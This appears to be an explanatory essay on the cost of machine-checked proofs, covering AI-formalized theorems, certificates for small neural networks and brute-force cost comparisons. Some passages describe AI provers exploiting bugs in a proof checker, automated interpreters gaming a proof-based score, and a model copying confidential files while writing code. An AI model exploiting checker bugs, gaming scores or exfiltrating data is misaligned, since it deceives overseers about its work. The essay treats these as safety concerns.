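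An AI system can spend a large budget on a hard theorem and produce nothing usable. Fiducia, a programming-language project, describes a four-day attempt to finish one Rocq proof with Claude. The attempt cost about $3,000 and took more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, but five lemmas remained unproved. Many of the drafts were close, but a proof that is slightly wrong is not a proof. Gross made the same point to Filan, contrasting proofs with ordinary code, which often still works when it is slightly wrong.

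### The large proofs of late 2026

The largest run with public cost figures put a known proof into a form that a computer can check. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. In 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

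The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* puts the run at about six billion output tokens. Those tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, a comparable public model. Anthropic used an internal model, and its own costs are presumably lower. The output averages about 460 tokens per line of the finished proof. A line of code rarely needs more than a few dozen, so most of the output probably went into reasoning and discarded attempts.

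People contributed the platform for coordinating the agents as well as the original proof. In the first attempt, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built by a team that included members of Columbia University's DAPLab. According to DAPLab (2026), Prove2Me keeps all the statements in one tree, linked by Lean proofs, so that many agents can work on separate branches. Lean can check each of the 29,500 theorems individually, so the agents don't have to guess the whole proof at once.

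The table compares the cost of each proved theorem in these projects. The LemmaNet totals assume that the reported averages cover every condition attempted, and the Fermat figure uses the list price.

| Task | Source | Theorems proved | Total cost | Cost per proved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Acharya and colleagues | 212 of 244 | $1.44 | 0.7 cents |
| Competition problems, GPT-6 Luna | Acharya and colleagues | 202 of 244 | $2.25 | 1.1 cents |
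| Conditions from short C programs | Zhao and colleagues | 298 of 641 | about $308 | $1.03 |
| Conditions from larger C projects | Zhao and colleagues | 66 of 300 | about $360 | $5.45 |
| Steps of Fermat's Last Theorem | The Next Web | 29,500 | about $300,000 | about $10 |

Less is public about how much work it takes to discover new proofs. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, holds that solving 3SAT with n variables must take time that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI disproved it by finding a faster algorithm. The algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, so hardness results that rest on P ≠ NP are unaffected.

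According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model found the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. At the price used for the Fermat run, those tokens would cost $700. The full cost of finding results this way also includes the cost of attempts on problems the models fail to solve.

The public figures for the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, are about its size. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. An internal Claude model found the proof and wrote both versions, and Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. People played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*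 (Binder, 2026) credits that proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with internal Claude models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* news feed reported that checking the Lean version took under 48 hours.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of cost because a lab can run many agents at once. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, compares the 17 hours OpenAI needed to verify its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean with an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page, and concludes that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 10,000. But the older figure counts a person's working hours, and the newer one counts elapsed hours for an unstated amount of computing. The comparison therefore shows a large gain in speed but much less about the change in cost.

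### Which part of a network certificate AI can shorten

All of these measurements come from mathematics and ordinary software. A compact proof about a network combines a general mathematical argument Q, which someone has to prove once, with a computation C, which is a program that runs on each network's weights.

Q looks like the easiest part to hand over to an AI system. Gross and colleagues' cubic proof uses averages, worst cases and inequalities, and Gross expected that a proof assistant could handle it. If a formal version took 200 lemmas and each lemma cost as much as a proved condition from LemmaNet's larger programs, the total would be about $1,100. The same proof would apply to every network of that design.

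The loop would also catch mistakes that are easy to make on paper. Suppose a model forgets that the attention scores depend slightly on position, and claims that the score of a wrong answer on 10, 20, 50, 30 is halfway between its scores on two pure sequences. Lean would reject that step and show the remaining goal, in which the terms for position don't cancel. The model could then repair the proof by taking the worst order for each combination, as Gross and colleagues did.

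Inventing a strategy is harder than formalizing one, but a system can discard bad strategies before trying to prove them. It can run a proposed C on a few small networks whose true accuracy is known from brute force. If C returns 99.95% for a network whose accuracy is 99.92%, the strategy is unsound, and no proof of Q exists. If C returns 5%, the strategy may be sound, but the bound is too low to be worth proving. Only strategies that pass both tests need a proof of Q, and running C takes very little compute compared with the model calls.

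The code for C also needs a proof that it computes what Q assumes. By Gross's figure of 10 to 100 lines of proof per line of code, a 300-line program would need 3,000 to 30,000 lines of proof, which is a large job for a specialist. At the Fermat run's list-price cost of about 2.3 cents per finished line, the proof would cost roughly $70 to $700.

In his interview with Filan, Gross argued that automation makes it tolerable for a proof to be 10 to 100 times as long as the code it covers. Linux has about 30 million lines of code, so a proof about it might need between 300 million and three billion. Nobody could pay experts to write that much, but one could pay for the computing. Gross and his coauthors have since used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, as described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much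 larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

A Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude turned existing tests, which feed a program random inputs and check for crashes, into proofs that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. A certificate for a neural network similarly replaces a test on samples with a guarantee.

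Once the proof strategy is fixed, AI can't reduce the computation needed to run C. The cubic proof takes 34 million FLOPs regardless of who wrote it. An AI system might find a strategy that needs less computation, if one exists. There may be no short explanation for why the leftover attention scores in the largest-number network stay small, and in that case a better prover won't find one.

Each network may also need its own data, such as the table of gaps or the labels for the group-operation networks. A model can propose these too, but how well it does will depend on the feedback it gets. The gap table's check would show which entries to change, but a bound of 0% from Wu and colleagues' verifier doesn't show which label is wrong. A verifier that also reported how much each family of nodes adds to the error would give more useful feedback, much as Lean's messages do.

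Gross would rather avoid proofs about large, messy networks. He told Filan that for high-stakes uses it makes more sense to have an AI system write an ordinary program and prove things about that program. Where only a network will do, he would simplify it first, extract what it has learned, and have an AI system write a cleaner version that works on the same principles. Filan objected that people are still in charge of some tasks, such as landing an airplane, because nobody has written a program that does them well enough. Gross conceded that such cases might need a proof about a complicated system.

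### Grading an automated interpreter

AI systems can also produce many explanations of networks, and someone has to decide which ones are right. Gross gave Filan the example of OpenAI's early work in which one GPT model labeled the neurons of another. He liked the work but found it hard to say how much to trust the labels. A label such as "active on French text" might fit every example a reviewer looks at and still be wrong about many others.

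A compact proof is a better target because it has to account for all the inputs. Whatever an explanation leaves out either lowers the bound or lengthens the proof, and a fluent explanation that doesn't lead to a proof would score zero. For the largest-number network, the explanation behind the cubic proof gives a bound of 95.3%. With the same amount of computation, brute force could check only a tiny fraction of the inputs and would guarantee well under 1%.

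When scoring a proof, a grader would have to count the FLOPs of the underlying computation C. Otherwise, an automated interpreter could submit a succinct proof of a brute-force run.

The interpreter might also score well by proving an unhelpful theorem. Gross thinks this is less of a problem when the proof is more compact. Suppose the theorem is only that a second model judges the network's outputs to be safe. A short enough proof would show which parts of the network are responsible for that judgment. People could then see whether the outputs look safe because they are safe, or for some worse reason.

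Filan wasn't convinced that this would help with the risks he cared about most, such as a rare input that leads to a catastrophe. Gross suggested proving the claim for a much wider set of inputs, for instance all texts up to a certain length. That makes a compact proof harder to find. Filan concluded that the plan depends almost entirely on compact proofs existing, which made him more pessimistic, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted. The argument seems sound for small networks, where such proofs exist. For whole language models, which still lack meaningful bounds, the score can't yet separate good explanations from bad ones.

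### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem in the file. It can't confirm that this is the theorem people have in mind. The ETH proofs show how the two can differ. OpenAI's paper gives a running time of

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

but its original Lean theorem has (log log n)² in place of log log n. For a puzzle with a million variables, and ignoring constants, the extra factor makes the exponent about 4.3 times as large. The weaker theorem still disproves ETH, but it isn't the one in the paper.

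Novaknown also reports that both labs' Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers gave running times for an ordinary computer. In November, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher who works with Claude agents, reported machine-checked proofs that connect the two for both labs. Anthropic kept the file containing its formal statement short so that people could read it, and a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both labs' statements by hand. AI models, not people, compared Anthropic's Lean proof with its paper.

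Mistakes in theorem statements also affect benchmarks. Acharya and colleagues note that several miniF2F problems, as written in Lean, are either false and so impossible to prove, or trivial, which inflates scores. In Xu and colleagues' system, one language model translates the software into Lean and another proves properties of the translation, so a translation error can lead to a correct proof about a different program from the actual software.

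In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs take less effort to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right model of a system and the right claims about it. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of expertise, but the examples above support their argument.

A small mistake in how a formal statement defines a right answer can make a certificate about a network worthless. Suppose the statement counts an answer as right if no other answer has a higher score. A network whose weights are all zero gives every answer the same score, so it would be "right" on 100% of inputs. A person might miss this problem when reading, but testing the definition on a few networks with known behavior, including a useless one, would reveal it.

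### Searching against a flawed checker

A bug in the checker is more dangerous when a program searches for the proof. A person's honest mistake is unlikely to be the exact one that a kernel wrongly accepts, but a program that submits thousands of attempts and stops at the first success will use any bug it comes across. If the theorem is false, any accepted proof must exploit a bug.

Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help, shows that proof checkers can be exploited. Checking a proof with a second kernel makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

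Rocq lets an author mark a lemma as admitted, so that later steps can use it without a proof. The five lemmas left over from Fiducia's attempt were admitted. A proof that depends on such lemmas passes the check even if the proof assistant has no bugs, so the reader has to have the proof assistant list everything the theorem assumes. In an assessment of the Fermat proof, which Anthropic quotes, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard specifically noted that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

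Xu and colleagues' practice of trying to prove a claim's negation suggests another safeguard. If the same system proves both a claim and its negation, the checker or the assumptions must be faulty. For certificates of accuracy, testing the network on random inputs is even simpler. Suppose a certificate guarantees at least 95% accuracy, but the network gets only 900 of 1,000 random inputs right. A network that met the guarantee would almost never score so low, since the typical chance variation is about seven inputs. The test takes seconds and can expose a badly wrong certificate, though it can't confirm that a certificate is correct.

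### Proofs that nobody understands

A proof can be correct and prove the right theorem without helping its readers understand the result. Novaknown, citing the journal *Science*, reports that the first version of OpenAI's ETH proof was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt told *Scientific American* that nobody understood the two labs' papers. About a month after the announcements, Cook (2026) wrote in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation had appeared. A prover that stops at the first proof Lean accepts does not search for a simpler one.

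Human understanding cannot replace a checker either. According to Novaknown, László Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks of points and links have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it.

Whether an unreadable certificate is a problem depends on its purpose. An airline that needs a guarantee about a collision-avoidance network can rely on a machine-checked proof that nobody has read, provided the theorem statement is right. A researcher who wants to learn how the network works gets much less from such a proof. Filan raised this worry with Gross, saying that an AI system might produce compact proofs of a large model's behavior and that he might read one and feel "unenlightened at the end of it".

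Gross replied that a compact proof would at least settle whether a short explanation exists. The next task would be to translate the proof from mathematics into terms people can follow. He suggested two ways to make the translation easier. The proof could separate its account of the idealized network from the argument that the real network stays close to it, because the idealized part is short and holds most of the insight. An AI system could also produce a series of proofs of different lengths, so readers could start with a very short one that guarantees little and move on to longer ones with tighter bounds.

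## When the total cost beats brute force

A researcher who wants to understand a network may accept a certificate that takes more work than brute force. Someone who only wants the guarantee will choose whichever costs less, and the certificate costs less when

S + N(f + c) < N × b

Here S is the one-time cost of the proof strategy, f and c are the costs of finding and checking one network's certificate, b is the cost of brute force on one network, and N is the number of networks. Researchers have measured b and c for a few kinds of small network. S and f, the costs of finding proofs, have to be roughly estimated.

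### Computing time for the largest-number networks

Gross and colleagues report a total of under 1,000 CPU-hours. This is a loose upper bound on the computing used for their certificates, because it also covers training 755 networks and running brute force on 151 of them.

Suppose one processor core performs between 10 and 100 billion FLOPs per second. Then 1,000 CPU-hours come to between 2^55 and 2^58 FLOPs. Brute force on all 151 four-number networks takes about 2^54, so the experiments took more computing in total than brute force would. With five numbers, brute force takes 2^54 FLOPs per network and about 2^61 for 151 networks. That is several times the upper estimate of 2^58, so the certificates take less computing than brute force even if every experiment in the paper is counted.

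This conversion could be far off. Gross told Filan that brute force on a four-number network takes a minute to a minute and a half, which implies a machine running at about 2 trillion FLOPs per second. If the paper's hours are for a machine that fast, the ceiling rises to about 2^63, and the result for five numbers is no longer clear. With ten numbers, brute force on 151 networks would take about 2^93 FLOPs, a billion times the higher ceiling.

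### The price of a researcher's time

People's time costs far more than this computing. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads. In mid-October 2026, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, $200,000 rents one chip for about 73,000 hours. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOPs per second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, so a researcher-year costs about as much as 2^78 FLOPs.

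The table prices brute force at the same rate. The FLOP counts for four, five and ten numbers come from Gross and colleagues. Those for six to nine are interpolations, and all the prices are estimates.

| Numbers in the input | FLOPs for one network | Price for one network | Price for 151 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 0.01 cents | 2 cents |
| 5 | 2^54 | 1.4 cents | $2 |
| 6 | 2^60 | $1 | $180 |
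| 7 | 2^67 | $100 | $15,000 |
| 8 | 2^73 | $8,000 | $1.2 million |
| 9 | 2^80 | $700,000 | $105 million |
| 10 | 2^86 | $59 million | $8.9 billion |

A proof strategy that takes one researcher-year costs less than brute force for a single network only when the input has nine or more numbers. If the strategy covers 151 networks, eight numbers are enough. With four numbers, it would have to cover nearly two billion networks to cost less. An hour of the researcher's time costs about $100, as much as running a seven-number network on all 4.4 trillion of its inputs.

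The crossover hardly depends on the assumptions, because each extra number makes brute force about 84 times as expensive. If the strategy took five researcher-years, the crossover for one network would move from nine numbers to ten. In the more precise 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 is about 15 times slower, and the crossover stays at nine. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 rental contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. This increase of about 40% favors certificates, but it is tiny next to a factor of 84.

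Cheaper proofs wouldn't move the crossover much either. Even if an AI system could both invent the strategy and formalize it for $1,100, which was the earlier estimate for formalizing alone, the crossover for a single network would only move from nine numbers to eight.

### Paying for a weaker bound

These comparisons assume that the buyer is satisfied with the bound. If the buyer requires 95%, the cubic proof's average bound is high enough only for four numbers, where brute force costs a hundredth of a cent. At nine or ten numbers, where a certificate would begin to save money, the bound usually falls short.

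Someone who accepts a 90% standard could use most of the ten-number certificates. Brute force would save only 10% of its computation at that standard, so the certificate takes far less computation.

A larger range of numbers has a similar effect to a longer input. When ten-number networks handle numbers from 0 to 127 instead of 0 to 63, brute force rises from 2^86 to 2^96 FLOPs, while the cubic proof rises only from 2^28 to 2^31. The average bound falls from 91.4% to 88.2%.

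### Certificates that fail for some networks

The inequality also assumes that every attempt at a certificate succeeds. Wu and colleagues got a bound of at least 95% for only 45 of their 100 group-operation networks. Someone who needs that guarantee for every network would have to use brute force for the other 55.

Let p be the share of networks for which the certificate is good enough. The average cost per network, apart from S, is then f + c + (1 − p) × b. This is below b only if

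f + c < p × b

The verifier takes 0.75 seconds per network and brute force takes 2.20 seconds. With p at 45%, the right-hand side is 0.99 seconds, which leaves 0.24 seconds per network for everything else, including finding the labels that the verifier needs. That much H100 time costs about 0.02 cents, so the strategy would have to cover more than 500,000 networks to pay for one hour of a researcher's time.

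A quick test that predicts failure would help. Wu and colleagues found that one group of badly explained networks had a higher loss and larger weights than the others, both easy to measure. Their averages imply that the 45 networks that departed from the explanation had bounds close to zero. If a perfect test sent these 45 straight to brute force, the saving would rise from 0.24 to 0.58 seconds per network.

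The saving grows much faster with the size of the group. Rearrangements of seven objects form a group of 5,040 elements, 42 times as many as for five objects. If the explanation worked for seven objects with the same success rate and network width, brute force would take about 45 hours per network and the verifier about 22 minutes. The average saving would be about 20 hours, worth $55, so it would take about 3,650 networks to recover the cost of a researcher-year, compared with 1.4 million for six objects.

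### One strategy for many networks and many claims

If developing the strategies for the largest-number task took one researcher-year, they cost $265 for each of the 755 networks. Gross and colleagues say the mathematics behind the cubic proof applies more generally to tasks that retrieve one element from a list, so some of the cost could be spread over other tasks.

A certificate can also support more than one claim about the same network. These proofs split the inputs into cases and bound the accuracy in each case separately. If someone later cares more about certain inputs, they can give those cases more weight and add up the bounds again. Gross told Filan that this requires no change to the proof strategy, though the new bound may be much worse if the proof handles the heavily weighted cases badly.

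Brute force allows the same reweighting if someone stores the result for every input, which means 16.8 million results for four numbers and about 10^18 for ten.

### Many people who each want to check

The costs change more when several parties don't trust one another. A developer, a regulator and an insurer might each want to confirm a claim independently. If R parties check each network, brute force costs R × b, whereas a certificate still has to be found only once. The condition becomes

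S + N(f + R × c) < N × R × b

A certificate that takes more work to find than brute force can therefore still reduce the total work when several parties need to check the result. In the earlier crosscoder example, with a hypothetical language model and 100,000 features, running every token through the network and the crosscoder takes about 2.3 times as much work as brute force, and checking the result takes about 3% as much. The certificate takes more work than brute force if only one party needs the result, but for three parties it takes about 2.4 times the work of one brute-force run, compared with 3 times if each party runs brute force. This calculation covers only the amount of work, because crosscoder proofs don't yet give meaningful bounds.

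A similar calculation applies to neural network verifiers, except that the alternative to checking a proof is repeating the search, not brute force. Two parties who each run the search on a CORA image classifier need an average of 2,556 seconds in total, while one search that produces a minimized proof, followed by two checks, takes 2,115 seconds. The parties who check the proof also don't have to trust the verifier.

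Succinct proofs, which use cryptography to confirm that a computation took place, need many more parties to beat brute force. For a small digit-reading network, producing one took 4,500 times as long as the computation itself. At that ratio, a proof saves time overall only when more than about 4,500 parties would otherwise repeat the computation.

### What retraining does to a certificate

Any change to the weights invalidates the certificate, because the recorded computation used the old weights. The general argument still applies, so each new version adds f + c to the total and S stays the same. The cubic proof needs no special data for each network, so f is close to zero and recertifying a four-number network takes 2^25 FLOPs.

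The 151 largest-number networks are good evidence that a proof strategy can still work after a network is retrained. Each was trained from a different random start, which presumably changes the weights far more than an ordinary update does, and the cubic proof still gave bounds close to 95%, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

The group-operation networks are less dependable. A developer who retrained one from scratch would have about a 45% chance of getting a certificate for at least 95% accuracy. A developer who can choose which network to deploy could keep training new ones until one gets this certificate, which would take 2.2 attempts on average. This is practical for networks that train quickly, but not for a large language model.

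A verifier that records a branch-and-bound search has to redo more of the work when the weights change, because the multipliers at every leaf depend on them. After a small update, the verifier could try the old splits first and recompute only the multipliers, which should be much faster than a new search if the same splits still settle most cases. It may have to start the search again after a large update.

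Retraining also sets a deadline for finding a proof. If a developer replaces its model every month, a proof that takes six weeks to find is useless, even if it takes less compute than brute force.

### A language model on its own training data

The compute needed to check a claim about a language model by brute force depends on which texts the claim covers. The training set is the easiest case, because it is finite and the developer has already processed it. An example is the claim that the model's average loss on the training set is below some number.

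By a common rule of thumb, running a network takes about 2 FLOPs per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because it also works backward through the network to find how to adjust the weights. If training goes through the data once, running the finished model on all of that data takes a third as much computing as training. Brute force is the better choice unless finding and checking a certificate together take less computing than that.

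The table applies this limit to three hypothetical training runs, assuming an H100 costs $2.74 an hour and runs at top speed. Real programs run slower, so actual budgets would be a few times larger.

| Training run | Brute force on the training data | Most that a certificate can cost | Equivalent in researcher time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^22 FLOPs | $15,000 | 4 weeks |
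| 40 billion active weights, 15 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs | $900,000 | 4.6 years |
| 10^26 FLOPs of training | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOPs | $25 million | 127 years |

Four weeks is very little time to explain a language model well enough to prove anything about it. The budget for the largest run would be big enough for a research group, and a strategy that worked for that run could be reused for later models of the same design. But larger models may be harder to explain.

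In the best case, nearly all of this budget could go to finding the certificate. Gross's target for a good explanation is a proof whose length is about the number of weights plus the number of data points, rather than their product. Checking such a proof for the smallest run in the table would take about 10^12 operations, or a thousandth of a second on an H100. The crosscoder proof is far from this target, since finding it already takes more work than brute force.

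Gross told Filan that existing interpretability looks "horrible" when judged strictly by compact proofs. It can do slightly better than brute force with a long proof, or get a bound slightly better than nothing with a short one. He added that most interpretability researchers aren't aiming for a guarantee.

Also, few decisions depend on knowing the average loss on the training data for certain. A test on a million randomly chosen texts would give a very accurate estimate with a tiny fraction of the computation a proof would need. Such a proof is mainly useful for testing an explanation of the model.

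### A language model on all possible texts

A claim about every text a model could receive is much more valuable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, so nearly any certificate beats brute force, even if it isn't useful.

The useful comparison is with what the guarantee is worth to the buyer. If v is the most that someone would pay for a certificate that meets their standard, instead of relying on tests, then it pays when

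S + N(f + c) < N × v

Random testing is hard for a proof to beat. If a model fails on none of 3 billion random texts, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a billion texts of that kind. For a model with 40 billion active weights and texts of 1,000 tokens, those tests would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs and cost about $180,000 on the same assumptions. This leaves out the cost of judging the answers, which could be larger if a second model has to read them all.

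A certificate is worth more than this only if the buyer needs something that random tests can't provide. The most important example is protection against attackers who search for inputs on which the model fails, because they may find one even if the failure rate is one in a billion.

Gross gave Filan an example from ordinary software. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. This seemingly minor property also rules out every attack that lets an outsider run arbitrary code in the browser, because such code could print a document. A claim that unrequested printing is very rare would not rule out those attacks.

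The same reasoning makes a proof about a language model attractive and hard to find, since a narrow claim about all inputs can require an argument about nearly everything the model does. For a real model, the question is whether a developer could find a useful certificate within a realistic budget. Nobody has yet found one for a whole language model.

A weaker kind of guarantee might take less computation. Filan suggested that instead of multiplying out the tables of noise in a network, a checker could calculate a random selection of entries and, if those are small, infer that the rest probably are too. Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with. He imagined using proofs for the structured parts of a network and sampling for the parts that look random. But several routes through the network use the same tables, so errors along different routes may not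 be independent. The result would also hold only with high probability, though the randomness would come from the checker's choice of entries, which is safer than assuming that future users will send the same kinds of text as the testers did.

### Proving the model or proving what it writes

Gross doesn't expect proofs about large language models unless developers first change the models to suit the proofs. The alternative is to prove things about what a model produces. Filan brought this up when discussing "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal by David Dalrymple and others to give AI systems formal safety guarantees. He found the proposal ambiguous about whether the proofs should cover the AI system or its outputs, and Gross preferred the outputs. A small program that a model writes for a task is easier to prove things about than the model, and it takes less computing to run.

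Proofs about a program are also easier to keep up to date than proofs about a network. An engineer who changes one function has to redo only the proofs that depend on it, while retraining a network can change every weight at once. When Gross spoke to Filan, he and Rajashree Agrawal, a coauthor on the 2024 paper, were starting a company around automated proofs of software. One demonstration they had in mind was a tool that automatically proves that a program behaves the same after engineers reorganize its code. That theorem is easy to state because it is only a claim that the old and new versions are equivalent. A developer who retrains a network usually wants its behavior to change, so there is no equally simple theorem to prove after retraining.

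Proving a model's outputs correct costs less per use when each output is used many times. Suppose it costs $100 for an AI prover to prove a program correct. If the program runs a million times, the proof adds a hundredth of a cent to each run. If a model writes a million different programs that each run once, the proofs cost $100 million. A certificate for the model itself would cover all its future outputs for one price, provided that it guaranteed a strong enough property of them.

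Many outputs, such as medical advice, business plans and meeting summaries, also lack the exact specification that a sorting program has, so there is no theorem to prove about them. Even when there is, a proof about a finished program doesn't show what the model did while writing it, such as whether it copied confidential files to another machine. If the model can access such files, one has to restrict that access or establish something about the model's behavior.

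For some tasks, nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that performs as well as a neural network. Proofs about small neural network controllers, such as the one for the simulated drone in the 2026 verification competition, are already practical.

Gross still considers proofs about large models a good target for researchers who are confused about how a network works, or who want to use a lot of automated search to find an explanation. The proof is a way to find mistakes in the explanation, so even a failed attempt can be worthwhile. Failed bounds led Wu and colleagues to the gaps in their explanation of the group-operation networks. Running all 100 networks on every input would have taken under four minutes, but it wouldn't have revealed those gaps.
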